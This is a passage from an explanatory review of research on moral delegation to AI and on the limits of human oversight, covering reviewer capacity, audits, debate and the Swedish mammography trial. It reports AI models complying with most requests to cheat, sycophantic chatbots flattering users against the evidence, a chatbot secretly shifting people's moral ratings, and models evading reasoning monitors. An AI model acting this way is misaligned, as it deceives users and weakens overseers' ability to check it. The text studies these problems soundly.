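The result matters for human-over-the-loop arrangements because people direct those systems by setting goals too. A manager who tells a pricing agent to maximise revenue never has to tell it to mislead customers. Such arrangements should also include limits and reviews of the results, which the experiment left out. The experiment still suggests that a company should write the limits as explicit rules, because people are more honest when they have to say exactly what the machine should do.

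In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. In the die-roll game, they asked the human and the AI to cheat about equally often, in roughly a quarter of instructions by their own account. The AI models carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out only about 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money.

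In a tax task, the AI models carried out fewer such requests, about 60%. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, they told AI models to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

Adding an outright ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than reminding the models that dishonesty is unfair did. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all several generations old, so the rates for current models may be quite different. But a company that replaces staff with software still loses any refusals the staff would have made. On these figures, 60 to 75 of every 100 instructions to cheat would have failed with human staff. More dishonesty can therefore get through even if the managers are no worse at moral reasoning than before.

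### When people choose to delegate

Some people will spend extra time to act through an AI. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. Around 35% did so, and they gave away significantly less money than the others.

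Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, and prosocial participants, who usually care more about what others get, were more likely to use it than selfish ones. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT simply attracted people who already meant to keep more. It also fits the researchers' explanation that people who would feel guilty about keeping the money gain most from sharing the responsibility. People who considered the AI more responsible for the outcome were also more likely to use it.

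*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant, but if they did, they would never learn the outcome. The choice didn't affect participants' own pay, so greed can't explain why people delegated.

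In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated the decision to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people kept the decision, but people were more willing to give it to a machine than to another person. In earlier surveys about who should make moral decisions in general, people had preferred humans to machines.

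Making the donation real increased delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and reduced delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who could delegate to an AI also rated its abilities higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63). Hüholt and Szech interpret this as people persuading themselves that the AI is competent so that they can hand over the decision in good conscience. The difference is small, but participants were randomly assigned to face a real donation, so existing trust in AI can't explain it.

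The evidence on responsibility is weaker. People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and the gap was 0.24 points wider if they had delegated to an AI. But people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate. In the first experiment, 30 of the 68 people who chose the AI gave as a reason that it would decide better, although it was a model trained to imitate participants who had decided for themselves. Only 13 mentioned handing over responsibility.

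People also delegated more when they found the choice hard. In the second experiment, 41% of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17% of those who called it very easy. They rated the difficulty after deciding, so some may have been justifying what they had done. If the pattern holds at work, doctors would keep the straightforward cases and hand over the ones that teach them most. A hospital that wanted software to free doctors for hard cases would have to prevent this.

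### Advice that changes verdicts

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked the version of ChatGPT available two weeks after its 2022 release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They then showed each participant one of these answers and a version of the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a stranger into its path, depending on the version.

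Participants tended to agree with whichever answer they had read. In the version with the stranger, the advice reversed the majority view. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. Yet 80% of participants thought they would have reached the same judgement without the advice.

The analysis covered 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the others couldn't identify their adviser or what it had recommended. People who paid less attention may have been harder to sway. Everyone received advice, so the experiment shows that opposite advice led to different verdicts, but not how far either answer moved people from their own view.

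Later work supports the main result, with limits. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but that decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the advice influenced moral judgments even without an argument.

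Reasons did matter in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 165 participants answered 18 dilemmas, some after hearing answers that went against common moral views. A synthetic voice that gave brief reasons swayed people more than one that gave only answers, and about as much as six actors on a video call who all agreed with one another.

Unlike these experiments, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the new verdicts lasted. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from the best overall consequences, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again.

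The researchers used a method called process dissociation, which relies on two kinds of dilemma about harmful acts. In one kind, the harm leads to better results overall, and in the other it doesn't. If a person rejects a share *a* of the harmful acts that do not pay off and a share *b* of those that do, then

utilitarian leaning *U* = *a* − *b*

rule-based leaning *D* = *b*/(1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts whose benefits don't outweigh the harm, and 50% of those whose benefits do, has a utilitarian score (*U*) of 0.4 and a rule-based score (*D*) of 0.83. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning, both in the direction their chatbots had argued for. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

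This experiment comes closest to testing for a lasting loss of moral capacity, because people answered alone both before using the chatbot and well afterward. But it measured whether they favored rule-based answers, not how well they reasoned. Someone who rejected every harmful act without reading the details would get the highest possible rule-based score. The dilemmas were also the same each time, so participants could have remembered their earlier conclusions, and the study didn't test how they would judge a new case.

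In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found changes that lasted two weeks, in a smaller study of 53 people. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. For acts they had first judged mildly, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the discussion and 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that talked about other things.

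The design makes these figures hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. The comparison ratings averaged 5.4, close to the midpoint, so movements in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Lyu and colleagues assigned people to chatbots at random, so their result doesn't depend on such analyses.

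### Chatbots that flatter

Advisers can also change how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models thousands of descriptions of harmful acts and questions from people seeking advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

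The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight turns. Afterwards, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a 10% reduction. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, the reductions were 28% and 21%.

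The experiments had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap could come from the more critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Participants said what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it. The experiments therefore measured a changed verdict and less willingness to take responsibility immediately after one conversation.

In an exploratory analysis in a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. This suggests how flattery might do more damage over time. Noticing how a situation looks to someone else is part of moral capacity, and a teenager who discussed every quarrel with such a chatbot might get little practice at it. The experiments can't show whether this happens.

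Participants rated the sycophantic responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them that the advice came from an AI instead of a person did not reduce its effect.

### How much people delegate in real conversations

Experiments assign people a chatbot, so they can't show how often people choose to hand over moral questions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations fell into the most severe category of moral delegation, in which users systematically handed over their moral judgements, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

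The study also looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of these problems or of delegated judgement, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and seemed to send them almost unchanged.

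Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which a user had adopted a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values. That is weak reassurance, because they could detect a conflict only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Rates per conversation also don't show how many people delegate regularly, since some users may do it every day and most never. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, though they reported results that reflect poorly on it. For example, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk.

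These data come closest to measuring lost practice, but they cover only what people do with the chatbot. Someone who asks Claude whether to forgive her sister might otherwise have thought it through alone, asked a friend or avoided the question. Sharma and colleagues state that their measure "concerns outcomes, not capacities".

### What is known about unaided moral ability

No published trial appears to have tested people's unaided moral reasoning before and after months of AI use. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the literature on moral deskilling as mostly conceptual and narrative reviews. It also mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, by Ivanov (2023), and presents its modest result as consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflective work.

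There is equally little evidence that a questioning AI improves moral ability. There seems to be no trial of the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed. In one of the closest experiments, reported in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral questions with or without an AI teammate. People with a supportive AI backed up or qualified more of their claims, scoring 0.86 against 0.76 for groups without AI. A contrarian AI made no difference, which is mild evidence that being challenged isn't enough. But the AI was present throughout, so the results don't show what participants could do without it.

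*Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement* found that people understood moral concepts better after using a teaching chatbot than after passive exposure, though reading also helped. But people can understand a concept and still fail to notice when it applies. For example, a doctor can define autonomy correctly and still miss a patient's refusal in the notes.

Lessons from human teachers can improve students' answers to moral dilemmas for at least a month. In *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students*, Qi (2026) randomly assigned 16 university classes in China to four weekly ethics sessions or to their usual lessons. The sessions included discussions in which teachers prompted students to reason instead of giving them verdicts. Students wrote answers to six dilemmas about using AI in their studies, and two raters scored the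 answers without knowing the student's group or when each answer was written.

On a five-point scale, the ethics classes gained 0.35 points more than the others by the end of the course, and 0.23 points of that advantage remained four weeks later. The scoring guide drew on principles taught in the course, and students faced the same six dilemmas each time, so some of the gain may be familiarity with the test. The trial also didn't vary how much students used AI. Still, it shows that researchers can measure moral reasoning reliably enough to detect a change over a few weeks.

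### A trial that could test the claim

To find out whether delegation erodes moral capacity, researchers could work with hospitals that already plan to buy software that gives moral recommendations. They would randomly assign each ward to one of three conditions for a year: doctors decide without AI, get a recommendation for each case, or get only questions from the software. They would analyse trainees separately from experienced doctors.

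Every doctor would take a test without AI before the year began, at its end and again after six weeks of unaided work. The test would need several features:

- The cases are new each time, so that nobody can repeat a remembered answer.
- Some files contain a moral problem that nothing flags, such as an earlier refusal of surgery in a patient's notes.
- Some cases come in pairs that differ in one important detail, such as the patient's reason for refusing.
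- Doctors explain some decisions to an actor playing a relative, since moral capacity includes acting on a decision.
- Raters who don't know the doctor's group or the test date score what the doctor noticed and how well the reasons fit the case.

The raters shouldn't score the verdicts themselves on questions where thoughtful people disagree. Lyu and colleagues' participants still leaned towards their chatbot's principles two weeks later, so a doctor might adopt the software's views and still reason well about them. Scoring her verdicts would make that look like a loss of ability. The researchers should also log how many decisions each doctor makes unaided and ask how responsible she feels, to tell all four effects apart.

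If the trial randomised individual doctors, it would need about 390 in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Doctors on the same ward learn from one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unconnected doctors. If their improvements were as similar as those of classmates in Qi's study, randomising wards of 15 would raise the number to 390 × (1 + 14 × 0.067), or about 760 doctors per group.

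If experienced doctors who received recommendations did worse at the end of the year and were still behind six weeks later, that would be the first direct evidence of moral deskilling rather than reduced effort. Smaller improvements among trainees who used the software would point to never-skilling. If only the doctors who received recommendations fell behind, hospitals could keep the software but have it ask questions instead of making recommendations. If all three groups scored about the same, a large loss within a year would be unlikely, but the trial couldn't rule out a slower loss over a career.

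## Oversight when AI produces more than people can read or judge

A doctor with excellent professional and moral judgement still can't apply it to a case she never sees or a diagnosis she can't check. Oversight reaches a *volume limit* when the AI produces more than its reviewers have time to read. It reaches a *difficulty limit* when a reviewer couldn't tell whether an output was right even with unlimited time. AI is more likely to exceed the first limit as it gets faster, and the second as it gets more capable.

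Suppose hospital software summarises 5,000 patients' records overnight. Any doctor could check one summary against the record in ten minutes, but checking them all would take 833 hours. If the software instead suggests that one patient has a metabolic disorder the doctor has never heard of, she may be unable to judge that single suggestion even after an afternoon's reading. Hiring more doctors would help with the summaries, but to check the diagnosis the hospital needs a specialist or a test that can confirm it.

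A hospital that doesn't know whether its reviewers lack time or the ability to judge AI outputs could test them, without a time limit, on outputs whose mistakes it already knows. If the reviewers find the mistakes, they were short of time. If they still miss them, adding reviewers with the same training won't help.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect volume to overwhelm oversight of AI research long before experts can no longer understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

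### A simple model of coverage

If reviewers choose what to read at random, then

share of errors caught = share of output reviewed × detection rate

Suppose a team reads all 1,000 outputs that its AI produces each week. One output in a hundred contains an error, and the reviewers catch 60% of the errors they read. Then output grows fivefold while the team can still read only 1,000:

| | Errors produced | Errors in the part people read | Errors caught | Errors missed |
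|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs, all read | 10 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 4 |
| 5,000 outputs, a random fifth read | 50 | 10 | 6 (12%) | 44 |
| 5,000 outputs, the riskiest fifth read | 50 | 45 | 27 (54%) | 23 |

With random review, the share of errors the team catches falls to a fifth of what it was. The last row assumes that a risk score puts 90% of the errors in the fifth of the output that people read, which recovers most of the lost share. But the team still misses nearly six times as many errors as it did originally, because the AI makes more of them. For the team to miss only four errors a week again, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.17% with the risk score, or to 0.09% with random review.

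The reviewers could also skim all 5,000 outputs, spending a fifth of the time on each. Skimming would catch more errors than carefully reading a random fifth only if the reviewers still detected more than 12% of the errors. Anthropic's engineers could read about 9% of what their agents write, so random review would catch at most about 9% of the errors, even if the engineers noticed every error in what they read.

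The result with the risk score depends on several assumptions:

- The score separates good work from bad very well. It has to flag 45 of the 50 errors while flagging only 955 of the 4,950 correct outputs, or 19%.
- New errors resemble the ones its designers tested it on. A new model may fail in ways that the score rates as safe.
- Risky outputs take no longer to read than ordinary ones, and reviewers are as good at finding the errors in them. If each took twice as long, the team would get through only a tenth of the output.
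- The designers knew what to count as an error. A refusal of surgery that nobody wrote down, like the ninety-year-old's, would not raise the score.

### Signs that reviewers are stretched

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of less thorough review in public AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. The typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code by the end. The number of comments people wrote per thousand lines of code they reviewed fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate where there were signs of AI use, and to 46% where there were none.

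If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level. The match is only approximate, because 2.83 is the median increase across contributors, not the growth in total code. Still, one would expect a drop of about this size if reviewers' capacity had stayed the same while output grew.

Someone other than the author still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, the same share as in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of requests a quarter. People reviewed about half of such accounts' requests in 2024 and later less than 30%, though the share fell only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

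Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved, or that AI reviewers had already dealt with the small problems. Public projects may differ from the private work of AI companies. The study therefore gives reason to suspect that reviewers pay less attention to each line, but it can't show how many more errors they miss.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for AI-written research understand it. Existing audits of AI companies examine models, documents and procedures. In a comprehension audit, staff have to explain their work, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

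Auditors with access to the company's internal systems follow its research and pick a *contribution*, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. The auditors study it, then call in the people who directed the work and accepted the results, giving them too little notice to learn what they should already have known.

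In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. At least one of them must give an adequate answer about each important aspect. They don't have to explain the model's behavior beyond what current science can explain.

The auditors then grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company may not release any system that depends on the work, or use it internally, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Contributors can appeal, and the company may not discipline individuals for what they didn't know.

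Auditors need only a sample because they are looking for a general loss of understanding. If a share *f* of contributions would fail and the auditors examine *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, that chance drops to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Finding one failure in 17 audits is also weak evidence of how common the problem is, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 29%. Under the proposal, auditors choose some contributions because of warning signs, which should help them find rarer failures, but only the randomly chosen ones can be used to estimate the overall rate.

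Nearly all the work would still go unaudited, so much of the benefit would have to come from people preparing for a possible audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. No one knows whether a small chance of an audit has that effect on a researcher with forty agents running.

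People can also understand a piece of work and still miss errors in it, as programmers do when they ship bugs in their own code. But a team that can't explain how its experiment might fail is unlikely to notice when it does.

A harder problem is that the audits work by limiting output. If staff may accept only what they can explain, a company can move only as fast as its people learn, while a competitor without audits can move faster. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this pressure and think the strongest answer is binding rules for all the leading companies. They also note that auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail it. Nobody has yet tried the audits. The proposed next step is a pilot at a leading AI company, with no binding restrictions on its research.

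### Whether a human check still adds accuracy

Even if people could read everything an AI produces, some of it would still be too difficult for them to judge. A person who checks a system more accurate than they are may correct some of its mistakes and introduce others, so the combination can be worse than the system alone.

The standard evidence on this predates almost every AI system now in use. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone.

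The average combines very different results across tasks. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. When the AI alone did better, adding a person made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

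| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. If its mistakes had been unrelated to people's, either the person or the AI, or both, would have been right about 88% of the time for the hotel reviews and 95% for the birds. So there was room to improve on the AI's accuracy in both tasks, but only the bird-watchers did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

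Reviewers may also need to learn whether their decisions were correct. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no such feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or negative.

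No experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. But the explanation is plausible, because a doctor can learn that a tool does badly on blurred scans only if someone tells her which of its readings were wrong. In many jobs, nobody provides that feedback.

### Newer results in medicine

Trials with language models have mostly repeated the pattern of the older experiments. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctor did. Both arrangements helped doctors, but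 again doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

How much AI helps doctors depends partly on how accurate they already are. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered each question, saw the AI's answer and its sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

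After seeing the AI's answers, the dermatology doctors corrected 110 of the 215 answers they had first got wrong. They also replaced 23 of their 521 initially correct answers with wrong ones. In effect, the AI was a fairly good check on the doctors. The 23 reversals are more worrying for human oversight, because in each one a doctor gave up a right answer.

Doctors who work with AI may also become less able to sense when they are wrong. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a trial with 76 doctors. Those with AI made more correct diagnoses than those with only the internet, but when the doctors with AI were wrong, they were more often highly confident. The finding about confidence came from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, it matters for review because a doctor who feels sure has less reason to order another test or ask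 a colleague.

Human and AI judgements can also be combined without either side checking the other. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining separate human and AI judgements reliably beats either alone, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise favours this over showing people the AI's advice. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 79% of bowel growths and three doctors, working separately, each correctly diagnose 70%. If the hospital follows the AI unless all three doctors disagree with it, accuracy rises to 84%. This assumes that there are only two possible diagnoses and that mistakes are unrelated, and the gain of five percentage points takes three doctors' time.

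### What a weaker judge can contribute

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), announced in October with a paper in *Science*, reports a much wider gap between the AI and the doctors. The company's diagnostic system and individual physicians worked through simulated cases, and could ask for more information and order tests before naming a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. The physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

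If such a physician reviewed the system's diagnoses and replaced each one she disagreed with, the final answer would always be hers, and accuracy on the hard cases would drop from 83% to 36%. She can improve on the system only by recognising which of its answers are wrong and leaving the others alone.

Let *a* be the share of the system's diagnoses that are right, *d* the detection rate and *F* the share of right diagnoses she wrongly rejects. If *q* is the chance that her replacement for a wrong diagnosis is right, then

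accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*) × *d* × *q*

Suppose she rejects half the system's wrong diagnoses, and her replacements are right as often as the physicians were in the study:

| | Hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 83% | 80% |
| After review, if she rejects no right diagnoses | 86% | 85% |
| After review, if she rejects 10% of right diagnoses | 78% | 77% |
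| Share of right diagnoses she can reject before review does harm | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The margin is narrow because most of the system's answers are right and most of her replacements are wrong. The table probably overstates how well she does, since the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too. She would do better to refer the cases she doubts to a team of specialists. If they corrected 80% of the wrong diagnoses, she could reject up to 8% of the right ones in the hard cases before review did more harm than good.

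Recognising a wrong answer can be much easier than finding the right one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still know that it lowers sodium, and doubt the diagnosis because her patient's sodium is normal. Microsoft's study doesn't measure this ability, because the physicians did not review the system's answers. They also had no specialist teams, and the simulations can't show whether patients would have done better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones.

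### Using AI to help people judge AI

*Scalable oversight* is the attempt to keep human judgement useful when the AI is better at the task than the person judging it. The term dates from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to get the most out of limited human supervision when training AI. Bowman and colleagues later defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

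The usual approach is to have AI turn one hard judgement into several easier ones. In *critique*, a second model looks for flaws in the first model's answer, and a person checks whether they are real. For the unfamiliar metabolic disorder, the second model might point out that the patient's sodium is normal, which the doctor can verify in the patient's record. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers, and a person decides which has the better case. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent.

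Some experiments have gone well. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about short stories in front of judges who couldn't read the stories. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one.

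Those judges could have understood the text but hadn't seen it, and debaters could quote the relevant passage to them. A doctor facing a diagnosis beyond her training may be unable to follow the decisive argument. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Judges who lacked a text did better with debate than when answering alone, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics.

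The size of the gap in ability between judge and system also matters. In 2025, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker model would successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. They assumed a gap like that between two chess players when the stronger scores about ten points out of eleven against the weaker. They estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three. The models in all these experiments are well behind current ones, and games are a rough guide to real work.

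Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Companies do use AI to review AI, as with Anthropic's classifier for dangerous commands, but the classifier gives its own verdict instead of helping a person reach one. In the experiments on written rationales, evaluators tended to follow the AI's reasons when they couldn't check them, which is another reason for caution. An AI critic is most useful when it directs people to something they can verify.

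### When the checker shares the mistakes

An AI reviewer can read everything, so it removes the volume limit, but it may overlook the same errors that the first AI makes. Ghanem expresses the problem as a formula. Let *b* be the chance that the AI doing the work makes an error on a given task, and *t* the chance that the AI checking it misses that error. Averaged over all tasks,

share of tasks on which an error escapes = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

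The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and each model fails on 55% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones. Each then fails on 10% of tasks overall. An error gets past both models on 3.25% of tasks, nearly all of them hard, compared with 1% if their failures were unrelated.

Models from different companies can still share blind spots if they learned from the same public text and code. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. People share blind spots too, and a person who reads the AI's verdict before forming her own view is no longer an independent check. Ghanem therefore recommends measuring the overlap by planting known flaws and comparing how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the first model's own errors. In the example, the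 checker would miss 10% of flaws planted at random but 32.5% of the first model's own errors.

Ghanem's other remedies include checkers that work differently from language models, such as conventional software tests and formal proofs. A proof checker isn't prone to the same errors as a language model, so it can confirm a proof that no person has had time to read. But it can confirm only that the work meets its specification, the written statement of what it is supposed to do.

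Automated monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how advances in capability could weaken oversight. OpenAI reports in a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the models to try. A company that relies on such monitors therefore has to retest them with each new model.

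Ghanem argues that people must keep control of the specification, among other things, because a checker that tests work against a mistaken specification will approve the mistake. If a hospital's rule is to operate whenever the chance of survival is above 60%, any number of AI reviewers could confirm that the software applied it correctly to the ninety-year-old. Someone at the hospital still has to decide whether the rule should apply to a patient who doesn't want the operation.

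## Ways to organise oversight around limited human attention

If reviewers are to have time for questions like that, their employers have to stop spending it on checks that people do badly. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to make better use of a reviewer's attention, from enforced breaks to rewarding careful work instead of volume. Most come from research on older kinds of automation. A few are new, such as tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of them on people overseeing AI agents, and the evidence from elsewhere is uneven:

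| Design | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selective review by risk | Too much to read | Tested in a large randomised trial in breast screening |
| Approving plans or batches | Approval fatigue | In wide use, but nobody has measured how many errors people catch |
| Automated checks | Fatigue and volume | Tested against people in one large experiment, and by outside attackers |
| Seeded errors | Unknown detection rate | Tested as a way to measure reviewers; only proposed as a trigger for breaks |
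| Breaks and rotation | Falling attention | Mixed results in other jobs; only proposed for AI agents |
| Unaided practice | Deskilling | Only proposed, with indirect support from aviation |

### Sorting by risk: the Swedish mammography trial

Selective review means sending a person only some outputs, which are chosen by risk, uncertainty or sampling. The best evidence for it comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed the second reader.

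*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves.

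| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Among the first 80,033 women, the increase in cancers found was smaller and could have been due to chance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got better at working with the AI as the trial went on.

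The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This measure mattered because fewer readings might have let more cancers through. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found slightly fewer interval cancers with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes an increase of more than 18% unlikely, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase under 20%.

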